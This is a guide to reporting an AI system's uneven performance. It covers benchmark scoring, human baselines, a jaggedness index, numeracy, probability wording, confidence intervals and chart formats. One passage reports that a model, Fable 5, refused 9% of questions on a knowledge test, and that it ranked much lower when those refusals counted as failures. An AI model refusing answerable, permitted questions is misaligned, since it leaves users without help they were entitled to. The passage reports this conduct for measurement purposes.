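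Scores also depend on how a test groups its tasks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. A system that gets 95% of single sums right would pass about 60% of such exercises, although its arithmetic is no worse. Freelance projects are somewhat similar, since one bad part can spoil the whole project. If a project had 20 steps that all had to succeed, a system that got 96% of steps right would complete about 44% of projects, assuming the errors were independent. Multiple-choice questions raise scores, because someone who knows nothing can get a quarter of the answers right by guessing when there are four options.

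Scores on the same test can also differ for reasons unrelated to ability. Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that in Anthropic's comparison on one coding test, Fable 5.2 ran at a higher effort setting than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a cybersecurity test, the laboratories used different tasks. Vonk found that the cybersecurity and biology scores in the Fable column belonged to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, available only to vetted users. Someone writing for an ordinary office would have to leave those rows out.

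Refusals cause a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of the earlier Fable 5, which declined to answer 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. On other test collections, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when a second model answered the questions it refused, and much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. The stricter count is the right one for an office whose product has no second model to answer refused questions.

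A writer can also compare a system with earlier ones. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 2.5% as the best score on the freelance index when the index came out, and 15.8% for Fable 5. By comparison, 41.3% is a very large advance, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the 41.3% itself. A policymaker may need to know how fast the scores are rising, but someone with a project to hand over needs to know how the result would compare with a freelancer's.

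The simplest remedy is to measure every area in the same way. An office could give its AI assistant 100 typical tasks of each type and count how many results staff can use without changes. Where that is impractical and the writer has to rely on published tests, the scores need a common baseline.

### Choosing the human baseline

Morris and colleagues suggest comparing AI systems with either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Figures for ordinary adults may be easier to find, but experts are the better comparison for skills with economic or safety consequences. For instance, an AI system's hacking ability is best compared with that of expert programmers.

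The choice of baseline can determine whether the assistant looks good or bad. Suppose the office's staff, with their school French, would translate 60 of 100 letters correctly, and professional translators would translate 99 correctly. The assistant, with 95 correct, does much better than the staff but makes five times as many mistakes as the professionals. The useful baseline is whoever would otherwise do the work. If the office used to send its letters to an agency, the document should compare the assistant with professional translators.

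The writer should name the chosen comparison group and, where possible, use it for every area. The writer should also state which tools the model and the people have. Morris and colleagues compare a model with unaided people, but in practice both may have a calculator and a search engine.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing systems on ten cognitive faculties and reporting each result as a percentile of a human sample. Nonexperts can understand percentiles. A system above the median does at least as well as half the people in the sample. But even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

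### The clipped z-score

To put different tests on one scale, Morris and colleagues measure how far a system is from the human average in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely people's scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. For each area, the formula is

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, limited to the range from −*C* to *C*

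where *x* is the system's score, *μ* is the human average, *σ* is the human standard deviation and *C* is a cut-off such as 3. Without the cut-off, a calculator's score for arithmetic could be in the hundreds and swamp everything else. With it, a system slightly above the limit looks the same as one that is far beyond any human.

Their worked example covers two Google models in two areas. The maths test is AIME 2025, which is scored out of 15 and comes from the same competition as the test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. The visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

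| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maths | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, maths | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score works out as (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On a bell curve, that puts the model in about the top 3% of the human sample for maths, while its visual reasoning is in about the bottom 16%.

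### The jaggedness index and what it leaves out

The jaggedness index reduces such a profile to one number, the standard deviation of the system's own *z*-scores:

*J* = √(average of (*z* − *z̄*)²)

where *z̄* is the average of the *z*-scores. With only two areas, the index is simply half the distance between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an average of (1.99 − 1.02) / 2, or 0.49, and an index of (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has an average of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. The newer model is better overall and about 0.6 less jagged, because it improved more in visual reasoning than in maths.

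This is the same calculation used to measure the invented office assistant's unevenness, but with distances from the human average instead of success rates. The result is therefore closer to the error of someone who expects the system to do well and badly at the same things as people.

The index does not show which areas are weak. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 1.99 in visual reasoning and −1.02 in maths, its index would still be 1.50, but a user would need to check different work. A system that is equally bad at everything has an index of zero. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single value loses detail, and propose it mainly for testing hypotheses and tracking change between versions. A fall in the index between versions is not always desirable. They suggest that a smoother system may be better at carrying out complex plans, including dangerous ones, and may replace workers more abruptly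 than a jagged one that still needs people to cover its weak areas.

The index also depends heavily on the tests. In the example, a system with perfect marks on both tests would score 2.50 in maths and 1.57 in visual reasoning, because the human average on the visual puzzles is closer to the top mark, relative to the spread of people's scores. Its index would be 0.47. A system that got every question wrong would have an index of 0.52. A small difference in the index may therefore come from how much room each test leaves above or below the human average.

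The human sample matters just as much. In the worked example, the human maths scores came from students who had qualified for the competition, whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, while the visual reasoning scores came from a general sample. If the maths baseline were instead ordinary adults, and they averaged 1 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 1.5, both models would reach the cut-off of 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.91 to 1.26, without any change in the models. Morris and colleagues present the example only to illustrate the method, so it would be a mistake to quote 1.50 as a finding about Gemini.

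Nonexperts therefore have little use for the index. A policymaker who tracks successive versions of a system might find it useful if the tests and the human samples stay the same and the full profile appears beside it.

### The profile that users experience

Morris and colleagues believe showing people these profiles would help them decide how far to trust a system in each area. They also admit that the information might confuse users, and that people may need good interface design and public education to benefit from it. They call this an urgent research question and report no experiment on it.

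A second difficulty is that the profile users experience may differ from the one that benchmarks measure. Developers usually test a model, while users work with a product that may add search, memory or a clumsy interface. Some users write poor prompts and never get the performance that the tests recorded. Sometimes the test tasks are not much like real ones. Morris and colleagues suggest measuring both profiles and treating a large difference as a sign of a problem with either the product or the test.

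A writer can check how well an assistant works in practice by asking a few users to count its usable results for a week. If the assistant translates 95 of 100 test letters correctly but the staff get only 80 usable letters out of 100, the staff's prompts may be poor, or their letters may be harder than the test letters. Until the cause is known, the writer should report the staff's figure.

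## Stating performance in numbers and words that readers understand

Suppose the office gave its assistant 40 contracts to summarise, and staff could use 28 of the summaries without changes. The writer could report this as 28 out of 40, 70%, a 30% failure rate or "usually right". All four are accurate, but readers interpret them differently. Most of the evidence about such wording comes from medicine, weather forecasting and climate science. The few experiments on AI mostly concern a system's overall accuracy or its confidence in a single answer, so they offer only indirect evidence on how to describe performance in a particular area.

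### A percentage of what

*Who Wrote This?* (2026), which covers the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, describes a hypothetical instructor whose screen reads "98% AI-generated". She will probably take this to mean a 98% chance that an AI wrote the essay. But the number might be the share of sentences that look AI-written, a rank among other essays or a transformed score from the detector. "70% on contracts" is just as unclear. It could be the share of summaries without mistakes, the share of clauses summarised correctly or a reviewer's average mark.

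People misread unexplained numbers even when they want them. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), chatbot users consistently asked for the system's confidence in its answers. Some understood "confidence" as the probability that an answer was correct, others as agreement among sources, and others as a sign that the AI had already checked the answer.

Weather research suggests reporting the quantity that the reader's decision depends on. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments in which people deciding whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when they knew the probability of such winds. Matching the forecast to the decision mattered much more than whether it used percentages or counts, or positive or negative wording. An office manager deciding whether to check summaries needs to know how many she could have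 used unchecked, so the sentence should read "Staff could use 28 of the 40 summaries without changes."

### How many readers struggle with numbers

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Researchers measure it with short tests. One question, from a scale by Isaac Lipkus and colleagues, asks which risk is biggest: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. According to *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, some researchers use this question alone as a basic measure. The four-question Berlin Numeracy Test is harder. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* gives an example from it, which asks how many of 50 throws of a five-sided die would show an odd number, on average. The answer is 30, because three of the five sides are odd. When testing the general public, researchers often add three questions by Lisa Schwartz and colleagues,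 which help to distinguish between people with low scores.

Many educated people do badly on these tests. In *Assessing Risk Literacy Skills*, 184 American university students averaged 1.5 out of 4 on the Berlin test, and 13% got every question wrong. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025), 52% of 995 adults from research panels in Norway and the United States missed at least one question on a three-question test. Nearly half of the 995 had a university degree, so the general public may well do worse.

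Low numeracy also affects how people react to numbers they can read. The psychologist Ellen Peters and colleagues reported in 2006 that less numerate people were more easily swayed by whether a figure described success or failure. More numerate readers who see "70% correct" are more likely to work out that 30% is incorrect. A document for general readers should therefore state both percentages, along with any other figures readers would otherwise have to calculate.

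### Counts and percentages

The usual advice to replace percentages with counts rests largely on work by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage on problems that combine several probabilities. In their best-known problem, 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without. Readers must work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

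*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* presents a cancer-testing problem in natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined group of people. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive, or about 7.8%, have cancer.

Counts help a lot with such problems, though most people still fail. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 24% of people solved them with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Weber and colleagues found that many people who failed with counts had turned them back into probabilities before calculating. Managers did better in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, getting 38.8% of answers right with counts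 and 19.7% with percentages. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody understood the results as percentages and almost 30% understood them as counts, yet people rated the two versions equally useful. Writers therefore can't choose a format by asking readers which they prefer.

The same kind of problem arises whenever an AI system flags something. Suppose a detector catches 95 of every 100 AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 95 AI-written essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If half of the 10,000 are AI-written, 95% of the flagged essays are. Anyone describing such a tool should write out these counts using the share of AI-written essays that readers are likely to encounter.

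The large gains from natural frequencies come from problems where readers must combine several numbers. They are weak evidence that a single success rate is clearer as "28 of 40" than as "70%", and some evidence points the other way. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* reports that in a 2009 study by Joslyn and Nichols, people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. This may be because tomorrow happens only once, so a reader has to imagine a hundred days like it. That difficulty is probably smaller for a capability profile, because a test result is already a count.

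*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested different ways of stating an AI system's confidence in its answers. Fifty people judged whether skin marks were cancerous, then saw an AI's opinion and could change their minds. About a quarter of them saw no confidence figure. The others saw either a raw percentage, a percentage corrected to match the AI's real accuracy, or the corrected figure as counts out of 100 similar cases. Only the people who saw counts switched to the AI's opinion more often when it was more confident.

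Counts did not stop people from following bad advice. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 12 of 21 cases with counts and 8 of 18 with no confidence figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The design also gave counts an advantage over percentages, because the counts came in a sentence that explained what was being counted, while the percentage versions showed only "AI Confidence" and a number. The explanation may have helped more than the format, but with about a dozen people per version, the experiment was too small to separate the two effects.

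The sensible default is to give both the count and the percentage, as in "28 of 40 (70%)". Readers can use whichever form they prefer, and they can see from the count how small the test was.

### Keeping the denominator the same

Counts can mislead when they are out of groups of different sizes. In Kimihiko Yamagishi's 1997 experiment, people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. They seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group. The Lipkus question tests for a related mistake, because the option with the largest number, 1 in 1,000, is the smallest risk.

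Test sizes usually differ between areas, so writers should convert the results they compare to the same denominator. Suppose the office found mistakes in 10 of 200 letters. The assistant then made mistakes in 5 of every 100 letters and 30 of every 100 contracts, but a reader who saw only the counts, 10 letters and 12 contracts, might conclude that it is about equally good at both. A denominator of 100 is a good choice because the count then equals the percentage. Writers should also state the size of each test, because "30 of every 100" on its own could suggest that the office tested at least 100 contracts. Yamagishi's experiment was about deaths. Readers are likely to make the same mistake of comparing counts alone with AI results, but this is unproven.

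### Success rate or failure rate

A 70% success rate and a 30% failure rate are the same result, but people may respond to them differently. In a 1988 experiment by Irwin Levin and colleagues, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a "50% success rate" than when told it had a "50% failure rate".

Studies of automated systems have mixed results on whether people respond differently to an accuracy rate than to the equivalent error rate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reviews three of them. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that people used a diagnostic aid differently depending on whether it was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) found no difference between the two kinds of description for an AI, though either one reduced trust compared with giving no figure.

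In Vicente and Matute's experiment, 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease with the help of an AI. Some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, all with the same mix of dark and light cells. On the last five of those 10 samples, students who had seen no figure made significantly more mistakes than students who had read "20% wrong" (p = 0.022). Students who had read "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either group.

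Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but their data support only the weaker claim that "20% wrong" worked better than saying nothing. When the two wordings were compared directly, their results barely differed (p = 0.997).

Another result matters more for uneven systems. The students without a figure estimated the AI's overall error rate most accurately, yet they had followed its bad advice most often. Afterwards, they estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, when the true rate was 17%. The other groups estimated 27% and 35%. The AI failed on one kind of sample, and a good estimate of its average error rate did not help these students identify those samples.

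Stating an accuracy figure may not make people more careful. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which any stated accuracy made people rely on an AI more, even 50% on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. People may have taken any published figure as a recommendation. If a result is no better than guessing, the writer should say so next to the number.

The default is to state both the number right and the number wrong in one sentence, as in "28 summaries were right and 12 contained a mistake." This adds a few words but saves less numerate readers from having to subtract. If there is room for only one figure, the failure rate is the safer choice when missed mistakes do more harm than unnecessary checks.

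### What "likely" means to readers

Writers often replace a number with a word because they fear the number will look too precise. *Verbal probabilities* notes that many organisations, from intelligence agencies to doctors, prefer words for this reason. But two people can take the same word to mean very different numbers, and their readings also shift with context, such as how severe the consequences would be.

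Even official bodies define probability words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66% to 100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% at NATO. Ordinary readers usually take it to mean 60% to 80%, according to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*.

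The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how readers understand the IPCC's words for probability. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises their results. Readers seldom understood the words as the IPCC defines them. They took words for high probabilities to mean lower ones than intended, and words for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Some even reversed the order of the terms. Giving readers the table of definitions helped only slightly. In a later study with samples from 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself gave the numbers beside the word.

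Under the IPCC's definition, "likely to be correct" covers both the office assistant's contract summaries, at 70%, and its letters, at 95%. The phrase would therefore be useless to the manager, who needs to tell the two apart because only the letters meet her 80% threshold for unchecked use. Budescu's experiments were about climate, but nothing suggests that readers would agree more on what "usually reliable" means in a document about AI. The default is to state the number and add a word only if it helps, as in "usually right (70 of every 100)".

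### How sure the test result is

The assistant's 70% comes from 40 contracts. Another 40 would probably have given a somewhat different figure, even if nothing about the assistant had changed. A confidence interval shows how much difference chance could make. For a success rate from a small test, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of tests and *k* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

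centre = (*p* + *k*²/2*n*) / (1 + *k*²/*n*)

half-width = *k* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *k*²/*n*)

For 28 successes in 40, *p* is 0.70 and *k*²/*n* is 3.84/40, or 0.096. The calculation is

centre = (0.70 + 0.048) / 1.096 = 0.682

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.00525 + 0.00060) / 1.096 = 0.137

so the interval runs from 0.546 to 0.819, or about 55% to 82%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 56% to 84% here but breaks down for very good results. If all 40 summaries had been right, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 40 contracts had proved the assistant perfect. The Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%, which allows for mistakes in up to 9 of every 100 summaries.

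The interval measures how precisely the office knows the success rate, not how often the assistant fails. If the office tested 400 contracts and 280 summaries were right, the interval would shrink to between 65% and 74%, but the assistant would still get 30 of every 100 wrong. Readers can easily confuse the two. They may take "55% to 82%" to mean that the assistant does better on some contracts than others, or "the result is uncertain" to mean that the assistant is erratic. Writers can reduce the confusion by making the assistant the subject of one sentence and the test the subject of the next: "The assistant made mistakes in 12 of 40 summaries. Our test was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 18 to 45 in every 100."

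Experts misread confidence intervals too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, found misunderstandings in every group studied, including highly experienced and educated people. Strictly, "95%" means that if the office repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Most readers of a capability profile don't need this definition, but they do need to know that the range comes from the size of the test.

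Holst and colleagues measured how much a plain margin of error helps readers. Their participants read a summary of a trial on whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. The correct answer was that glasses might slightly reduce the chance or slightly increase it. About 27% of those who saw the margin chose this answer, compared with 2% of those who did not, so most people who saw the margin still misread it.

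In a version that described the strength of the evidence in plain language, adding the margin also made more people say they were "very unsure" about the benefit, when the intended answer was less extreme. They seem to have taken a statement about one number as a judgment of all the evidence. This was a medical experiment, but readers could easily misread an AI test result in the same way.

A confidence interval also leaves out some reasons for doubt. It applies to the office's work only if the 40 contracts were a fair sample of that work. If they were all leases, the interval would be just as narrow but would not measure performance on employment contracts. The writer has to state this limitation separately.

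### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Writers may leave out the range for fear that it will make the document look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a numerical range, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

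On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement reduced it significantly. The researchers then pooled the four online experiments and measured the effects in standard deviations:

| | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
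| Verbal statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

In the third experiment, trust in the number depended on how the uncertainty was expressed. A range in brackets after the figure did not significantly reduce trust, but a range without a central figure did, and so did a "±" after the figure. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust because readers did not notice that it expressed uncertainty. Among 1,531 readers who answered questions about a news story on the BBC site, adding a range to the unemployment rate did not reduce trust in either the number or the statisticians.

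*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a figure about COVID-19 patients who need hospital care. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26 points. The verbal statement also slightly lowered trust in the people behind the number, but the range did not significantly affect it.

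More recent reviews broadly agree that communicating uncertainty does little harm. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies found none. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and found small effects in both directions. For instance, admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while reporting disagreement among experts slightly worsened attitudes.

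An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies of environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. People's existing beliefs may also affect how they react, although the evidence conflicts. Van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes to immigration did not change how people responded to uncertainty about migration figures. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust more among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. If that holds for AI, a range around a good result could reduce trust most among enthusiasts.

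None of these experiments was about AI, and they measured trust in a number or its source, not decisions about whether to rely on a system. Keeping readers' trust also doesn't ensure that they trust a figure the right amount, since a figure from a small test deserves less trust than one from a large test. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in Britain, those who saw a range found the number no more uncertain than those who saw none. Ranges may reduce trust so little partly because many readers ignore them.

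The default is still to give the central figure followed by a numerical range, rather than only saying "there is some uncertainty". Because readers may not notice whether a range is wide, the writer should also say what the range means for their decision. For example, nearly all of the range from 55% to 82% lies below the manager's threshold, so the advice to check every summary is sound even though the exact rate is unknown.

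### One result for two kinds of reader

A version for readers with low numeracy could be:

> The assistant summarised 40 of our contracts. 28 summaries were right and 12 contained a mistake. You will need to check every summary before you use it. In everyday work, we expect mistakes in about 30 of every 100 summaries. We tested only 40 contracts, so the real number could be as low as 18 or as high as 45.

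For readers with high numeracy, the same result takes less space and leaves room for details that they can use:

> Staff could use 28 of 40 contract summaries without changes (70%; 95% Wilson interval 55% to 82%). That rate is below our 80% threshold for unchecked use. The interval reflects only the size of the test. We drew the contracts at random from last year's files, so results may differ for new types of contract.

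The first version puts the advice before the range, so a reader who doesn't finish the last two sentences still knows what to do. It gives the range as numbers of mistakes because that is what the reader has to look for, and it avoids the word "uncertainty". The second version includes the threshold so a reader with a stricter or looser standard can reach a different decision.

A writer rarely knows how numerate each reader is, and job titles are a poor guide, given how university students score. The simplest solution is to print the first version for everyone, with the second directly below it.

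## Laying out strong and weak areas in tables, labels and charts

A single result, such as the assistant's 28 usable contract summaries out of 40, fits into a few sentences. A whole capability profile usually needs a layout, because readers have to find the area they care about and compare it with others. Six layouts are common:

| Layout | What it makes easy to see | What it hides or distorts | Where the evidence comes from |
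|---|---|---|---|
| Facts box (a table of results with and without the product) | Exact results and a baseline | The overall pattern, if there are many rows | Drug advertising |
| Graded or coloured label | A quick verdict | Which areas are weak, if there is only one grade | AI products, but not separate areas |
| Bar chart or dot plot | Which areas are better, and by how much | The size of each test | General research on charts |
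| Heat map (a grid of coloured cells) | Patterns across many systems and areas | Exact values | General research on charts |
| Radar chart (a polygon drawn on spokes) | The outline of a profile | The size of the differences | General research on charts |
| Icon array (rows of figures or squares, some of them shaded) | One proportion, including the cases that go right | Comparisons across many areas | Medicine |

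None of the experiments behind this table showed readers an AI system's success rates in several areas and then measured what they expected of the system. The recommendations for most layouts therefore come from other fields, so a writer should test a layout on a few readers before relying on it.

### Facts boxes

Magazine advertisements for prescription drugs in America carry a page of fine print that lists the risks. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, physicians at Dartmouth, designed a replacement called the drug facts box, which resembles the nutrition panel on packaged food. It gives numbers for the benefits and side effects in people who took the drug and in people who took a placebo, so readers can decide for themselves whether the drug is worth taking. According to WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta shows that people who took the drug fell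 asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for those on a placebo, and slept 37 minutes longer.

To test whether the public could read such a table, Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2007) tried one for the breast cancer drug tamoxifen on 274 people, who found it easy to read, according to Dartmouth Medical School's *Inside the Box* (2007).

Two randomised trials in 2009 then compared the boxes with real advertisements. HCPLive explains that the control group in each trial saw the complete advertisements for two drugs, while the other group saw them with a facts box in place of the fine print. One trial used two heartburn drugs. The other used a statin and the blood thinner Plavix, according to KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers*.

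In the heartburn trial, 68% of the people who saw the boxes chose the objectively better drug, compared with about 30% of those who saw the ordinary advertisements. In the other trial, 72% of the people with the boxes correctly stated how much the statin reduced their risk, compared with 9% of the control group, most of whom overestimated the reduction.

These effects are large, but the tables were compared with fine print that was easy to improve on because manufacturers did not have to list benefits in it. The trials show that people make better choices when they get the right numbers in a clear table, but not that a table works better than a chart or a paragraph with the same numbers.

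The facts box is still the best starting point for a capability profile, because its readers also had to weigh several good and bad results and choose between options. Its most useful feature is the placebo column, which gives every result a baseline. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The box shows that the drug did no better than a placebo on memory, reasoning or daily functioning, and gives the rates of brain swelling and bleeding. Without the placebo results, readers could not have known that the drug did not improve these outcomes.

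### Icon arrays, bars and heat maps

An icon array usually shows 100 small figures and shades the ones to whom something happens. Much of the evidence for using it comes from people with low numeracy. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment on the mistake of comparing raw counts from groups of different sizes. Of 100 patients who took a drug, 5 died, compared with 80 of 800 who did not take it, so the drug halved the death rate. When readers saw only the numbers, 71% of those with low numeracy overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy.

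Icon arrays reduce this mistake and improve understanding even among people with very low numeracy, according to research summarised in *Beyond Fracture Probability*. They may also make differences easier to notice. Participants in *Too Worried to Judge* rated risks of 20% and 33% differently when they saw icons, but equivalently when they read counts. The same experiment found some evidence that icons have a stronger emotional effect. In a capability profile, icons could therefore make an assistant's failures seem worse than a table would.

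Icon arrays may add less to a profile that already gives every result out of 100, because the common denominator removes the cause of the mistake. They are also not clearly better than bar charts. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* reports little evidence that they are superior for people with low numeracy. It cites a survey by Durand and colleagues in which people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for those with low incomes, understood risks better from bar charts and preferred them. Some participants in the paper's own randomised experiment still liked icons because they showed the "whole picture".

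Bars have a more general advantage. The statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked the ways in which charts represent quantities, and put position along a common scale first. Bars that start from the same line allow this kind of comparison, and so does a dot plot, which marks each result with a dot on a shared scale. For a short profile, the writer can combine bars with icons by giving each area a single row:

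```
Scheduling   ■■■■■■■■□□□□□□□□□□□□
Contracts    ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■□□□□□□
Letters      ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■□
```

Each row represents 20 typical tasks, and the filled squares are results that staff can use without changes. Readers can compare the rows by length or count the failures. Ten areas would need 200 squares in this layout but 1,000 in the usual icon arrays. The combination is a reasonable guess from two lines of research but has not itself been tested.

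A heat map suits larger comparisons, such as a dozen systems in ten areas. If a whole column is pale, an official can see at once that no system does that task well. But Cleveland and McGill placed shading near the bottom of their ranking, so each cell should also contain its number. The colours should change where the reader's decision changes. If everything above 75% is dark green, 76% will look the same as 95%, although the office manager would check the first and not the second.

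The choice among readable charts may matter less than these comparisons suggest. Li, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *From Perception to Decision*, asked students to choose an academic mentor using research profiles drawn as bar charts or pie charts, and found only minimal differences in their decisions. (Pie charts don't suit capability profiles, because success rates in separate areas do not add up to a whole.)

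### Showing how sure each result is

Most charts show the precision of a result with an interval, drawn as a line through the dot or the end of the bar. People often misread these lines. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several evaluations in which people drew better conclusions from quantile dotplots, which place a fixed number of dots, often 20, above a scale. Each dot represents an equal chance, 5% if there are 20, so readers can estimate a probability by counting dots.

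Kay, Kola, Hullman and Munson developed the dotplot format to show bus arrival times in *When (ish) is my bus?* (2016). People's estimates of probabilities varied somewhat less with dotplots than with smooth curves. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) then tested whether people made better decisions with them. They randomly assigned participants to one of twelve displays, including intervals, verbal descriptions, curves, dotplots and a single predicted time. Participants decided when to leave for the bus stop, and their pay depended on the outcome. Those who saw 50-dot plots earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than those who saw only a predicted time.

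*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that a perfectly rational participant would have needed only the predicted time. Each bus in the experiment had a different average arrival time, so anyone who knew all the possibilities could have worked out the rest from the average. Real participants could not do this, and the 5 points measure how much the display helped them.

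A dotplot could answer the office manager's question about contracts. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible before the test, Bayes' rule gives about a 5% chance, after 28 successes in 40, that the true rate is above her 80% threshold. A 20-dot plot would show 19 dots below the threshold and one above. She could see that checking every summary is almost certainly the right policy without knowing what a confidence interval is.

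Hypothetical outcome plots are an animated alternative in which each frame shows one set of results that could be true given the data, and the viewer sees how much the frames differ. In a 2015 experiment by Hullman and colleagues, people compared two or three uncertain quantities much more accurately with these animations than with error bars. For most questions about one quantity, people did about equally well with either format. An animation might therefore help readers judge whether a system is really better in one area than another, but only on a screen.

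No format is best for every task. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) tested intervals, animations, curves and dotplots, each with and without a line marking the average. Adding the line made people discount the uncertainty slightly, and the displays that led to the most accurate estimates did not lead to the best decisions.

Unfamiliar formats also need an explanation. In a pilot test for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), readers who did not know quantile dotplots found them fuzzier than a smooth curve. In a second pilot that explained the dots, readers ranked them as more concrete. One sentence may be enough, such as "Each dot is one of 20 equally likely values for the true rate."

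One of these findings has some support from research on AI. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain an AI's predictions were, and both a dotplot and a needle on a dial helped. This is a reason to show uncertainty even if the writer can't produce an elaborate chart. But the experiments tested uncertainty about individual predictions, whereas a profile reports uncertainty about a success rate.

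### What goes wrong with radar charts

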